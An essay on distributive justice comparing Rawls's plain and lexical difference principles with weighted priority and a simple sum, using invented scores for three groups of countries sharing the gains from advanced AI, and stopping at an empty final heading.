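# Lexical and Non-Lexical Priority to the Worst-Off in Sharing the Benefits of AI

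## What are the rules, and what would they be sharing out?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring very large gains, and nobody yet knows which countries, firms or workers will receive them. People need to agree on a rule for sharing those gains before they find out, because once the winners know who they are, they have good reason to resist any rule that would reduce their share. Agreement is easier while anyone might still lose out, but a rule chosen that early must give sensible results whatever happens.

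The most famous rule of this kind is the difference principle, which John Rawls (1999) proposed in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. It requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls also described a more detailed version, the lexical difference principle. Critics who share his concern for the poor but find his rule too absolute often prefer weighted priority, or prioritarianism. On that view, a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, but never infinitely more.

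### What counts as a benefit of AI

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to extend the gains from AI to people and countries that would otherwise miss them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines the international kind as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's "economic or broader societal benefits". Some gains spread without any plan, so Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, separate what reaches poorer countries passively, through markets, from what arrives through a mechanism built to send it. They also warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" may hide the extraction behind the profits. For example, a country whose clinics run on a foreign firm's free AI model can lose the service when the firm changes its terms.

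*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* sorts the options into resources for developing AI, access to advanced AI systems, and financial benefits. These reach different people. A cash payment can help a household that has never used a computer, but free access to an AI model cannot. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) put the number of people without Internet access at two billion. Financial benefits can also take several forms. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) uses a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, as a common yardstick, but leaves open whether cash is better than public services, worker ownership or targeted credits.

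Know-how can matter more than any of these. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, while mothers and children died in births that it could have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, shared the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, by filing an open patent that let rival manufacturers use the design without paying.

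Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. This is a claim to more than an opportunity to benefit, and it is separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. It rules out exclusive benefit for inventors and their backers but does not fix anyone's share, and they accept that some people may be due more than others. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* also leaves the shares open, and its equations do not establish that anyone ought to share the gains, or with whom. The paper does deny that the country hosting a leading AI firm has the only legitimate claim on the profits, since these may depend on workers, data, public research and natural resources in many other places.

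Dividing the benefits of AI still requires a distributive rule. The difference principle and its rivals rank whole arrangements by how well off people are overall, rather than dividing an AI dividend directly. "Advantage", the usual shorthand for how well off someone is, might mean income, welfare, or what Rawls called primary goods, which are things any rational person would presumably want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. A cheque, a free AI tutor and a cheaper vaccine all count in the same way, through the difference they make to somebody's position. An equal share of AI profits for every country could therefore rank below unequal shares.

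### The difference principle in Rawls's theory

Rawls wanted principles of justice for what he called the basic structure of society, its political constitution and main economic and social arrangements. He reasoned that cooperation makes a better life possible for everyone than each could have alone, but that people disagree over how to divide what it produces because each prefers a larger share. Principles of justice are meant to settle that disagreement. He defended his own principles by asking what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, a thought experiment he called the original position.

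His principles come in a fixed order. Equal basic liberties come first, including the vote, freedom of speech and freedom of conscience. Fair equality of opportunity comes next, and it holds that people with similar talents and similar willingness to use them should have similar prospects whatever class they start in. The difference principle governs income, wealth and positions of authority only within those limits. Except in extenuating circumstances, no economic gain can justify cutting back a basic liberty.

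In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI systems now help to run courts, welfare offices and lenders, and so fall under the principles that apply to the basic structure. He suggests that the basic liberties may now include protection against invasive surveillance. If they do, an AI programme that used such surveillance to raise the poorest incomes would be unjust even if it satisfied the difference principle, because the basic liberties take priority.

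Rawls illustrated the principle with entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. People born into the entrepreneurial class have better prospects, and this inequality is just only if lowering those prospects would leave the workers even worse off. Rawls said that a defender of the inequality has to argue, for example, that the higher rewards encourage investment and innovation that raise wages. He did not claim that they do. Anyone defending large profits for AI firms would have to make the same kind of argument.

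The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that the difference principle requires the least advantaged to do better than they would under any other feasible economic system that respects the prior principles. An arrangement that makes the poorest a little better off fails the test if another would help them more. Gabriel's matching standard for AI is that a system should make the worst-off as well off as it can, compared with alternative designs.

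In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls applied his principles to representative people in broad social positions and not to named individuals, which makes it fairly natural to speak of groups. But he assumed a single society, closed off from all others, and warned that relations between states might need different principles. Applying his rule to groups of countries therefore extends his theory in a way that he did not in that book.

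### Three rules and one example

Imagine three groups of countries with equal populations, called Low, Middle and High after their present position. An index measures the advantage of a typical person in each group. Governments can choose among three schemes for developing AI and spreading its gains. The numbers are invented, and give each group's score on the index once a scheme has run its course.

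| Scheme | Low | Middle | High | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 70 | 112 |
| B | 12 | 45 | 120 | 177 |
| C | 13 | 31 | 72 | 116 |

To state the rules exactly, list the positions under any scheme from lowest to highest as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and those under a rival scheme as y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. The subscripts mark ranks, not particular groups. If a scheme gave Low 30 and Middle 12, x₁ would be 12, Middle's number, and Middle would be the worst-off.

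The plain difference principle ranks x above y if x₁ > y₁. If x₁ = y₁, it ranks them equally, whatever the other numbers are. Economists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum. Rawls avoided the term because it is also the name of a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

Under the lexical difference principle, or leximin, we also start by comparing x₁ with y₁. If they are equal, we compare x₂ with y₂, then x₃ with y₃, and so on until two numbers differ. The scheme with the higher number at that point is better. Two schemes tie only when their lists match entirely.

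Under weighted priority, the better scheme is the one with the larger total g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), where each x is the number of points one position has. The function g always rises, so a gain to anyone counts for something, but it rises more and more slowly, so an extra point counts for more at 12 than at 120. Rawls granted that a view of this kind is less egalitarian than his own and perhaps "more plausible at first sight".

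A simple sum is a useful benchmark beside these. It counts every point equally, whoever gets it, as a classical utilitarian would.

| Rule | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference principle | C first; A and B tie | Low has 13 under C and 12 under A and B |
| Lexical difference principle | C, then B, then A | Low decides for C; Middle's 45 against 30 then puts B above A |
| Weighted priority | Depends on the weights | How much more a point counts at the bottom than higher up |
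| Simple sum | B, then C, then A | Totals of 177, 116 and 112 |

The rules also differ in the information they need. The plain and lexical principles require knowing only which of two positions is higher. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so C would still come first if Low had 12.1 instead of 13. A sum, weighted or not, requires a scale on which a point for Low and a point for High are comparable amounts. Rawls counted the lighter requirement in favour of his principle, saying that it is enough to identify the least favoured person and work out what that person would rationally prefer. It is also convenient for an index that has to cover income, health and access to technology in dozens of countries.

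### Two meanings of "lexical"

"Lexical" is short for "lexicographical" and refers to the order of words in a dictionary. "Cat" comes before "cot" because their first letters match and "a" comes before "o"; the third letters don't matter. Rawls used the term mainly for the ranking of his principles, which puts liberty first, then opportunity, then the difference principle. In debates about the worst-off, however, writers use it for two different things, which often causes confusion.

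Some people use "lexical priority to the worst-off" to mean that no gain to others, however large, can make up for a loss to the people at the bottom. The plain difference principle already has this feature. Moving from C to B would take one point from Low and give Middle 14 and High 48, yet the plain principle still ranks C higher. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2021), from a course on political philosophy and economics, contrasts the difference principle, which gives the worst-off class absolute priority, with prioritarianism, which only gives that class's interests extra weight.

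In the name "lexical difference principle", "lexical" also refers to an order of priority among everyone else. If two schemes are equally good for the worst-off, the second worst-off have absolute priority over the third, and so on to the top. A scheme giving 12, 29 and 500 therefore ranks below A, which gives 12, 30 and 70, because one point for the middle group outweighs 430 for the top group. The plain difference principle ranks the two schemes equally.

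The lexical version therefore does no more for the worst-off than the plain difference principle does. The two rank schemes the same way except where the plain principle leaves a tie, which the lexical one may break. "Non-lexical priority" is also ambiguous, since it could mean either the plain difference principle or weighted priority. To avoid confusion, "absolute" can describe priority that no gain to others can outweigh, and "lexical" only the version that breaks ties by turning to the next worst-off group, and so on upward.

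### Pareto improvements

The last set of terms comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A weak Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A strong Pareto improvement makes everybody better off. Moving from A to C is a strong improvement, since Low and Middle gain one point each and High gains two. Moving from A to B is a weak one, since Middle gains 15 and High gains 50 while Low stays at 12. Neither B nor C is a Pareto improvement on the other, because each is better for somebody.

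The strong Pareto principle ranks even a weak Pareto improvement as better. It is called "strong" because it covers changes that help only some people and harm no one, as well as changes that help everyone.

Rawls, who preferred the word "efficiency" to "Pareto optimality", called an arrangement efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. He observed that many very different arrangements meet this condition, so efficiency alone does little to help us choose between them. Serfdom may be efficient if every serious reform would leave the landowners worse off. In the example, B and C are both efficient and A is not. Most people who reject efficiency as a full account of justice still accept the strong Pareto principle as a minimum, because it is hard to see who could complain about a change that harms nobody.

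A simple sum, weighted priority and the lexical difference principle all meet that minimum, because they rank B above A. The plain difference principle does not, because it ranks the two as equal even though B offers 65 more points and takes nothing from Low. Rawls knew of this gap and stated the lexical version to cover such cases, though he thought they were unlikely to arise in practice.

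## How can the difference principle violate strong Pareto?

The tie between A and B goes back to section 13 of *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls explained the difference principle with two curves. One joins distributions that are equally just, and the other shows which distributions a society can achieve. The difference principle conflicts with strong Pareto when the second curve has a flat stretch.

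### Rawls's two curves

With only Low and High, we can plot each distribution on a graph, with High's position on the horizontal axis and Low's on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins all the distributions that a rule treats as equally just. For a simple sum over groups of equal size, the curve is a straight line, because one more point for High exactly makes up for one fewer for Low. For the difference principle, Rawls drew an L with its corner on the 45° line, where both groups have the same amount, and its arms running straight up and straight to the right. If both groups start at 12, High can rise to 70, 120 or a million while Low stays at 12, and the distribution remains on the same curve. Rawls wrote that, from the standpoint of the difference principle, there is "no gain" when one person's situation improves "unless the other gains also".

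The contribution curve shows which combinations of prospects for Low and High are possible. It starts from a hypothetical state in which everyone has equal primary goods, and traces how Low's prospects change as High's improve. Rawls assumed that it rises at first, because cooperation benefits both sides. After its peak it falls, so further gains for High come at Low's expense. The points below are invented, and include the positions of Low and High under schemes A and B. Scheme C is not available in this example.

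| Point | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 10 | 10 |
| E | 40 | 11 |
| A | 70 | 12 |
| B | 120 | 12 |
| F | 150 | 11 |

The difference principle selects the point where the contribution curve touches the highest L. If the curve had a single peak, there would be only one such point. Maximizing the simple sum would select F, further along the curve, where High's gain of 30 outweighs Low's loss of 1.

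Between A and B, however, the curve runs flat at 12, along the horizontal arm of the L. Every point on this stretch touches the highest L that the society can reach, so the principle gives no reason to choose one over another. Yet each step to the right is a weak Pareto improvement, since High gains and Low loses nothing. Rawls drew no curve of this shape, but Boyer (2024) did in *On The Univocity of Rawls's Difference Principle*, and marked the two ends of the flat stretch as separate solutions. At the left end, no change can raise both groups at once. The same is true at the right end, which is the only point on the stretch where it is also impossible to raise either group without lowering the other.

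### A tie, an improvement or an injustice?

Rawls's wording supports three different verdicts on the move from A to B.

On the tie reading, A and B are equally just, as the L-shaped curves imply. This reading fits Rawls's instruction that "we simply maximize the expectations of the least favored position". It also fits his definition of a perfectly just scheme, in which no change in the prospects of the better-off can improve those of the worst-off. A, B and all the points between them meet that definition.

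On the lexical reading, B is better than A. This follows directly from Rawls's statement of the lexical difference principle. He also claimed that when the difference principle is fully satisfied, nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In A, High could gain 50 points without anyone losing, so if his claim is true, A does not fully satisfy the principle.

A weaker version of this reading holds only that B is permissible. Rawls called a scheme unjust when the expectations of the better-off are "excessive", meaning that the worst-off would do better if those expectations were lower. Cutting High from 120 to 70 would do nothing for Low, so B passes this test. But being permissible doesn't make B better than A, as strong Pareto requires.

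On the forbidding reading, B is worse than A. Rawls wrote that the better-off may justly expect more only under a scheme that "improves the expectations of the least advantaged", and that the gap between entrepreneurs and unskilled workers is "permissible only if" lowering it would hurt the workers. Lowering High from 120 to 70 would not make Low worse off, so High's extra 50 points do not meet this condition.

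Rawls gave two of these verdicts in the same paragraph. On his L-shaped curves, 12 each is exactly as just as 12 for Low and 120 for High. But he also wrote that an equal distribution is to be preferred unless another distribution makes both people better off, which ranks 12 each higher.

| Reading | Verdict on A and B | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Equally just | Fails, because B does not rank above A |
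| Permission only | B is not unjust | Remains open until something ranks B above A |
| Lexical | B is better | Holds |
| Forbidding | A is better | Fails, because B ranks below A |

Both readings that fail still accept every strong Pareto improvement, because a change that helps everybody must raise the lowest position. They fail only on changes that leave the worst-off where they are. The tie reading fails because it gives no reason to prefer B, though it allows a government to choose B for some other reason, such as a larger total. The forbidding reading contradicts strong Pareto directly because it requires a government to reject B.

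Strong Pareto also compares how particular parties fare, while the difference principle compares positions, whoever occupies them. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), a draft paper, illustrates the difference. Ann has $75,000 and Ben has $40,000. Under a new scheme, the higher position pays $100,000 and the lower one $50,000. If Ann keeps the higher position, both gain. If they swap places, Ann falls from $75,000 to $50,000. Any rule based only on the list of positions treats the two cases identically, but only the first is a Pareto improvement. The lexical difference principle still satisfies strong Pareto, because a change that helps some parties and harms none lowers no position on the list and raises at least one. But it also approves many changes that harm somebody. In the move from A to B, the groups keep their places, so this complication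 doesn't arise.

### How commentators have sorted the readings

Boyer reports that G. A. Cohen called the lexical rule the "canonical version" of the difference principle and the rule based only on the minimum the "familiar version". Derek Parfit also thought the lexical rule was the best interpretation of Rawls. In *Who are the least advantaged?*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) agree that this is the usual interpretation but deny that Rawls intended it. They think he gave absolute priority to the total or average benefit of the least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst-off.

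Van Parijs (2003), in *Difference Principles*, sorts schemes by what would happen to the worst-off if the better-off had less or more. At A, Low would lose if High had less, and would stay at 12 if High had slightly more. At B, Low would stay at 12 if High had slightly less, and would lose if High had more. Both schemes are perfectly just by Rawls's usual formula, that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. But Van Parijs also finds two narrower variants in Rawls. In the more egalitarian variant, inequality must improve the position of the worst-off, so only A is perfectly just. In the less egalitarian variant, inequality must only avoid harming the worst-off, but a scheme falls short if the better-off could have more without harming them, so only B is perfectly just.

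Van Parijs concludes that Rawls endorsed both variants and should have kept the less egalitarian one. He connects that variant to the choice of principles by people who don't know their own place. They want as much as they can get and don't care about the gap between themselves and others, so if two schemes have the same minimum, they will prefer the one with more at the top. He connects the more egalitarian variant to Rawls's appeal to reciprocity. He adds that the less egalitarian variant extends easily to many groups, where it becomes the lexical difference principle, while extending the other raises "tricky problems".

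Boyer rejects the idea that Rawls was ambiguous. He treats each theory as a main rule plus a second rule that breaks ties. For two groups, the lexical rule maximises the worse-off position and then the better-off one. On his reading, the difference principle maximises the worse-off position and then minimises inequality. Under the difference principle, a change from (2, 3) to (2, 5), where only the richer group gains, is therefore unjust. Boyer acknowledges that Robert Nozick had already noticed this implication when he objected that the principle would rank (7, 5) above (8, 5). Boyer accepts the result and defends it.

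Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, also give equality a role, but their rule chooses B over A. It first discards every distribution that allows a weak Pareto improvement, then picks from the rest the one with the smallest gap between the best-off and the worst-off. It discards A because B is available. If C is also available, B and C both remain, and the rule picks C because its gap is 59 points and B's is 108. Boyer compares gaps as soon as the minimum is equal, so he would choose A over B even though A is inefficient.

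Shenoy and Martin prove that, with two groups, their rule always agrees with Rawls's principle, provided that the lexical version settles any ties. If Rawls's principle chooses *a* and their rule chooses *b*, the worse-off group does at least as well under *a*, because Rawls's principle maximises its position. The gap between the groups is also at least as large under *a*, because *a* is efficient and *b* has the smallest gap of any efficient distribution. So the better-off group must do at least as well under *a* too. But *b* is efficient, so neither group can do better than it does under *b* without the other doing worse, and the two choices must be the same.

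With three groups, the proof needs a further assumption about the middle group. Suppose there are only two options. The first gives Low 12, Middle 14 and High 70, and the second gives them 11, 40 and 60. Both are efficient. Rawls's principle selects the first because Low gets more, while Shenoy and Martin's rule selects the second because the gap between High and Low is 49 rather than 58.

Boyer's claim that the principle has only one meaning is hard to reconcile with what Rawls wrote. It explains the passages on mutual benefit well, but it requires treating the L-shaped curves as half of the principle and the lexical version as little more than an aside. Van Parijs's view fits the text better. Rawls probably used incompatible wordings because he expected them to lead to the same choice in practice.

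### Chain connection and close-knitness

That expectation rests on an assumption about how people's prospects move together. Rawls introduced two such assumptions, chain connection and close-knitness.

Chain connection means that if an advantage for the best-off raises the lowest position, it also raises all the positions in between. Suppose that Low, Middle and High start at 10, 20 and 40. A change to 11, 24 and 60 fits this assumption, but a change to 11, 19 and 60 violates it, because Low and High gain while Middle loses. If Low does not gain, Middle can either gain or lose, so changes to 9, 25 and 60 or to 9, 15 and 60 are both consistent with chain connection. Shenoy and Martin argue that the economist Kenneth Arrow missed this when he called the assumption clearly false. His example combined lower income tax for the rich with lower welfare payments, and chain connection doesn't apply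 there because the poorest lose.

Close-knitness means that nobody's prospects can change without everybody else's changing too, especially those of the worst-off. The others' prospects may move in either direction and by any amount. If High goes from 70 to 120, close-knitness holds if Low goes from 12 to 12.1 or 11.9, but fails if Low stays at exactly 12. Of the two conditions, the move from A to B therefore breaks only close-knitness, and the change to 11, 19 and 60 breaks only chain connection.

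Only close-knitness rules out the conflict with strong Pareto. If Low's position always changes when anyone else's does, nobody can gain while Low's position stays the same, and the tie, lexical and forbidding readings all choose the same scheme. Chain connection instead supports Rawls's claim that everyone benefits when inequalities help the worst-off.

Rawls said that he would not examine how likely the two assumptions were to hold, though he did give reasons for optimism. He thought that chain connection may often hold in a just society, because its institutions serve interests that everyone shares and its offices are open to all. He defended close-knitness by arguing that whenever the better-off stand to gain significantly, there will "surely be some way" to help the less advantaged too. Boyer takes this to mean taxation. A government that could make B happen could presumably also take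 3 points from High in tax and give them to Low, which would result in 15, 45 and 117. Even the plain difference principle ranks that above A.

Rawls stated the lexical version anyway because he did not want the difference principle to depend on his assumptions. He had assumed close-knitness to simplify the statement of the principle, and he admitted that it could conceivably fail, "however likely or important in practice". The lexical version covers that possibility. He then returned to the simpler form because he expected the general laws governing a society's main institutions to prevent such cases. The simpler form also fits his remark in the next section of the book that social wisdom lies partly in accepting "the need for clear and simple principles".

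Otsuka rejects the claim that close-knitness makes the lexical version unnecessary. He argues that the claim holds only if we limit comparisons to neighbouring points on the contribution curve, moving from left to right. If we remove the flat stretch from the earlier table, the curve peaks at A and then falls through F. It now has no flat parts, which is how Rawls described close-knitness in terms of his graph. But Low has 11 at both E and F, while High has 40 at E and 150 at F. If the only choice is between E and F, perhaps because they result from two very different tax systems, the non-lexical principle again ranks them equally. Rawls's verbal definition is stricter than his graph, because it rules out any change that alters High's share and leaves Low's the same, however big the jump. Rawls's argument depends on the stricter definition, which is less plausible.

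Van Parijs finds close-knitness plausible within one country and one generation, since it is hard to imagine an important inequality there that has no effect on the worst position. He says it may fail across countries or generations, because the worst-off may be people whom a policy cannot reach. This leaves open whether it holds for the gains from AI.

### Reciprocity and waste

Boyer defends the forbidding reading by appealing to Rawls's picture of society as a cooperative scheme for the good of everyone who takes part. If the economy moves from (2, 3) to (2, 5), Low, the poorer group, has contributed labour to a larger output and received none of the increase. Borrowing from game theory, Boyer calls Low the "sucker" and describes the richer group as something like a free rider.

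Van Parijs offers a related argument about justifying inequality to the worst-off. Under A, we can tell them that any more equal scheme would leave somebody even worse off than they are now. We can't tell them this under B, because A is more equal and its worst-off group also has 12. Van Parijs thinks that people will find inequalities harder to accept without this justification. He also corrects Rawls, who seemed to promise the worst-off that they themselves would do worse under any alternative. Those particular people would almost always do better under some feasible scheme, so the claim can only be about whoever is worst off under each scheme.

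Whether reciprocity counts against B depends on what we compare B with. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls wrote that the more advantaged should not be better off "to the detriment of the less well off". High's gain under B is not to Low's detriment. In the next sentence, which Otsuka also quotes, Rawls added that institutions may take advantage of people's luck only "in ways that benefit everyone, including the least favored". Compared with equality, B meets this condition, since Low has 12 instead of 10. B fails it only if we start from A and require each further step to benefit everyone.

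Otsuka argues that Rawls had no good reason to move the starting point in this way. There is a special reason to use equality as the baseline, but the other points on the curve are just the results of different tax rates, and we can compare any of them directly with equality. He makes this argument about schemes that lower the position of the worst-off, but it also applies to the flat stretch. A defender of the forbidding reading can reply that the extra inequality in B still needs a reason, and that Low gets nothing in return for it. This demand is reasonable if inequality is bad in itself, but reciprocity alone does not justify it.

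The main objection to the forbidding reading is that it wastes benefits. Refusing B does nothing for Low and leaves both Middle and High with less, although Middle, at 30, is far closer to Low than to High. Boyer acknowledges that most economists treat accepting this kind of improvement as close to a moral truism, and that people who did not know which position they would occupy would accept it too. Rawls seems to have taken the more egalitarian line in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness*. He said that where two contribution curves peak at the same height for the worst-off, the one whose peak is "to the left of the other is best", meaning the one that gives the better-off less. Otsuka reports the philosopher Frances Kamm's point that this amounts to levelling down, or making some people worse off without making anyone better off, and adds that it contradicts the lexical version.

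Boyer answers that there is always a better use for the surplus, so a society should look for something like (3, 4) rather than accept (2, 5). But if (3, 4) is available, the plain difference principle already prefers it, and we don't need a rule against (2, 5). The forbidding reading makes a difference only when no such transfer is possible. It might still be useful as a threat, since High would have a reason to look for ways to include Low if High could not gain otherwise. However, this argument about incentives doesn't show that B is worse than A once the search has failed.

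Cohen's work raises the question of why the search would fail. He criticised the "Pareto argument for inequality", according to which it is irrational to refuse a move away from equality that benefits everyone. According to Van Parijs, Cohen held that people committed to the difference principle would not need higher pay to do the work that helps the worst-off most. If so, A and B may not be the only options. Perhaps Low stays at 12 under B only because High would work less if the government taxed the extra 50 points. In that case High's own decision creates the tie, and High can hardly cite it as a reason to keep the whole gain. Rawls could answer that his principle governs institutions, not personal choices about work. In other cases the obstacle doesn't depend on what High will accept, for example when no payment or service can reach Low. Cohen's objection doesn't apply there, and rejecting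 B would make High worse off without helping Low.

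## What does lexical priority gain, and what does it cost?

The lexical version accepts B, as it accepts every weak Pareto improvement, because the lowest position to change in such cases always rises.

### What the tie-break adds

The people who gain from the tie-break need not be rich. Suppose ten countries all stand at 12, and a programme of free AI tutors raises nine of them to 20. The tenth has no reliable electricity and stays at 12. Under the plain difference principle, the programme is no improvement because the lowest position is still 12, but under the lexical version it is an improvement because the second-lowest position has risen to 20. A rule meant to help the poorest should surely give some credit for helping nine-tenths of them, so this case is a stronger argument for the tie-break than High's extra 50 points.

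The tie-break also covers transfers among people above the bottom. Sen's *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974) tests several rules against the requirement that, when people have the same needs, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as it does not reverse their order. Suppose a tax under B moves 20 points from High to Middle, changing 12, 45 and 120 to 12, 65 and 100. The plain principle fails the test because it ranks the two distributions equally. The lexical version passes because Middle has gained.

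### The theorem that leaves only leximin

Leximin is the only rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity together. Anonymity requires equal treatment of all parties, so it does not matter who holds which position. For example, 12 for Low and 45 for Middle is exactly as good as the reverse. Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, applies to changes that raise a worse-off party and lower a better-off one, keep the two in the same order and leave everyone else's position unchanged. It holds that such a change does not make things worse, however small the gain and however large the loss.

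The theorem states that leximin is the only consistent ranking of all possible distributions that meets the three requirements. Several economists reached versions of it in the 1970s. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) use a stricter equity axiom in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, under which the change counts as an improvement and not merely as no worse. They credit the argument to Hammond, who acknowledged a debt to Steven Strasnick. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen started with the two-person case because he thought it showed the reasoning behind leximin most clearly.

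The two-party proof is short. Let x and y be two schemes with positions x₁ ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y₂. Anonymity allows us to assume that the same party is the lower one under both. If the lists match, the schemes are equally good. If x is higher at one position and no lower at the other, strong Pareto ranks x above y. Leximin agrees in both cases. That leaves the case of conflict, where x is better for the lower party and worse for the higher one:

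y₁ < x₁ ≤ x₂ < y₂

We can choose a third distribution z with y₁ < z₁ ≤ z₂, z₁ < x₁ and z₂ < x₂. Moving from y to z raises the lower party and lowers the higher one without reversing their order, so by Hammond equity z is at least as good as y. Moving from z to x raises both, so by strong Pareto x is better than z. Therefore x is better than y, as leximin implies.

For example, leaving out Middle, B gives Low 12 and High 120, while C gives them 13 and 72. Suppose a third distribution, z, gives them 12.5 and 70. By Hammond equity, z is at least as good as B, and C is better than z because it gives both more, so C is better than B. The argument needs z because Hammond equity, applied directly to B and C, would show only that C is no worse. It doesn't matter whether z is achievable, but the rule must be able to rank it.

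With more parties, we can repeat the trade, pairing the worst-off with one of the others each time. Here are the steps from B to C with Middle included again.

| Distribution | Low | Middle | High | Reason it is at least as good as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 45 | 120 | |
| Trade with Middle | 12.3 | 30 | 120 | Hammond equity |
| Trade with High | 12.6 | 30 | 70 | Hammond equity |
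| C | 13 | 31 | 72 | Strong Pareto |

The total falls from 177 to 116 along the way, but under the three requirements this is no reason to stop. Hammond (1979) shows more generally, in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, that under conditions like these, whatever standard of equity we adopt for conflicts between two people, when everyone else is indifferent, becomes the standard for the whole society. Leximin is one of the standards he covers.

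### Losses that never add up

The table also shows what is wrong with the rule. Low's gain of one point outweighs Middle's loss of 14 and High's loss of 48. A gain of 0.001 would also outweigh them, because we can divide it into pieces as small as we like. The number of people who lose doesn't matter either. With a billion people above Low, we would need a billion trades, but each would be acceptable under Hammond equity, and Low's gain would still outweigh all the losses.

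Sen considered this the least acceptable feature of leximin. He found it reasonable to side with the worse-off of two people, at least if we cannot tell how much each stands to gain or lose. But "does this really make sense in a billion-person community", he asked, if everyone else's interests go the other way? He traced the problem to the seemingly harmless condition that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it. He proved that adding this condition to the two-person rule makes one person's interest prevail over any number of opposing interests, including those of people whom the choice affects badly. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare the result to a dictatorship by whoever is in the lowest position that the choice affects.

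The plain difference principle has the same drawback. The lexical version produces more verdicts of this kind, because it gives the same priority to each higher position once the positions below it are tied, but these extra verdicts never go against the worst-off.

A defender can reply that losses to different people do not add up to a loss that anyone suffers. After the move from B to C, a typical person in Middle has 31 and one in High has 72, while one in Low has 13. No individual in Middle or High is as badly off as someone in Low, so none has a stronger claim to be helped. This is a serious reply when the gain to the worst-off is large. It is much weaker when the gain is 0.001, because then even a single person in Middle, who loses 14 points, seems to have the stronger complaint. Someone could accept Hammond equity for substantial gains and reject it for trivial ones, but that would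 be a different principle, because Hammond equity applies whatever the sizes of the gains and losses.

Giving the worst-off extra but finite weight is a middle position between lexical priority and a simple sum of benefits. Sen insisted that his criticism of leximin left the criticism of utilitarianism standing, since a sum can favour the better-off person even when only two people are involved.

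### The jump at equality

The other drawback applies only to the lexical version, which is not continuous. A rule is continuous if, whenever it ranks one scheme above another, the ranking stays the same under any small enough change in the numbers. The lexical version ranks B above A only because Low has 12 under both. If Low gets 12.001 instead of 12 under A, the lexical version ranks A above B, even though Middle has 15 points fewer and High 50 fewer than under B. Any increase for Low under A, however small, has the same effect.

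The plain principle is continuous because it depends only on the lowest number, which a small change in the numbers can move only slightly. It ranks C above B by a full point, so an error of a tenth of a point would not reverse the order. Raising Low to 12.001 under A turns a tie into a ranking of A above B, but this is consistent with continuity, which rules out only a jump from one ranking to its opposite.

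No rule can satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, Hammond equity and continuity together. Strong Pareto makes B better than A. If the rule is continuous, B must still be better after a small enough increase in what Low has under A. But the chain of trades shows that A becomes better than B as soon as Low has more than 12, because we can always divide the excess between a trade with Middle and a trade with High.

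If we keep continuity and relax strong Pareto, so that only a change that helps everybody has to count as an improvement, the plain difference principle is the only rule left. We can see why with A and B. Adding a tiny amount to every position under A makes A better than B, because Low then has more, and taking a tiny amount away from every position makes A worse. A continuous rule can't rank A above or below B when arbitrarily small changes can reverse the order, so it must treat them as equal.

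| Rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Hammond equity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference principle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical difference principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted priority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simple sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity therefore has to choose between strong Pareto and continuity. Continuity matters because measurements contain errors. Suppose that Low has 12 under both schemes, but a survey wrongly records 12.001 under A. The lexical version then selects A, which is a serious mistake by its own standard, because Middle loses 15 points and High loses 50 while Low gains nothing.

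But the plain principle would also select A on this survey. The two versions disagree only when the plain one ranks the options as tied, so switching to it would not have prevented Middle and High's losses. It would only change how we describe the result, because the plain principle counts A and B as equally good, so choosing A was not a mistake. In the opposite case, where Low really has 12.001 under A but the survey shows a tie, the lexical version selects B and Low loses a thousandth of a point. Discontinuity is therefore a poor reason to prefer the plain version. It is a better reason to doubt Hammond equity, the source of both versions' indifference to the size of a gain.

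Treating positions as equal when they are close, say within half a point, is an obvious fix, but it leads to circular rankings. Three schemes that differ only in what Low and Middle receive illustrate this.

| Scheme | Low | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 50 |
| Q | 12.4 | 40 |
| R | 12.8 | 30 |

P beats Q because Low's positions are within half a point and Middle does better under P. Q beats R for the same reason. But R beats P, because Low's positions, 12.8 under R and 12 under P, are too far apart to count as equal. So there is no best scheme. Rounding every figure down to a whole number avoids this cycle, but then 12.99 and 13 count as different, and the jump happens there.

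A discontinuous rule like leximin also has a practical drawback. Under the plain principle, we can score each scheme by its lowest position and compare the scores. No single number can do this for leximin when positions can take any value on a continuous scale, so officials would have to publish the whole list of positions for each scheme.

### What each version must be able to measure

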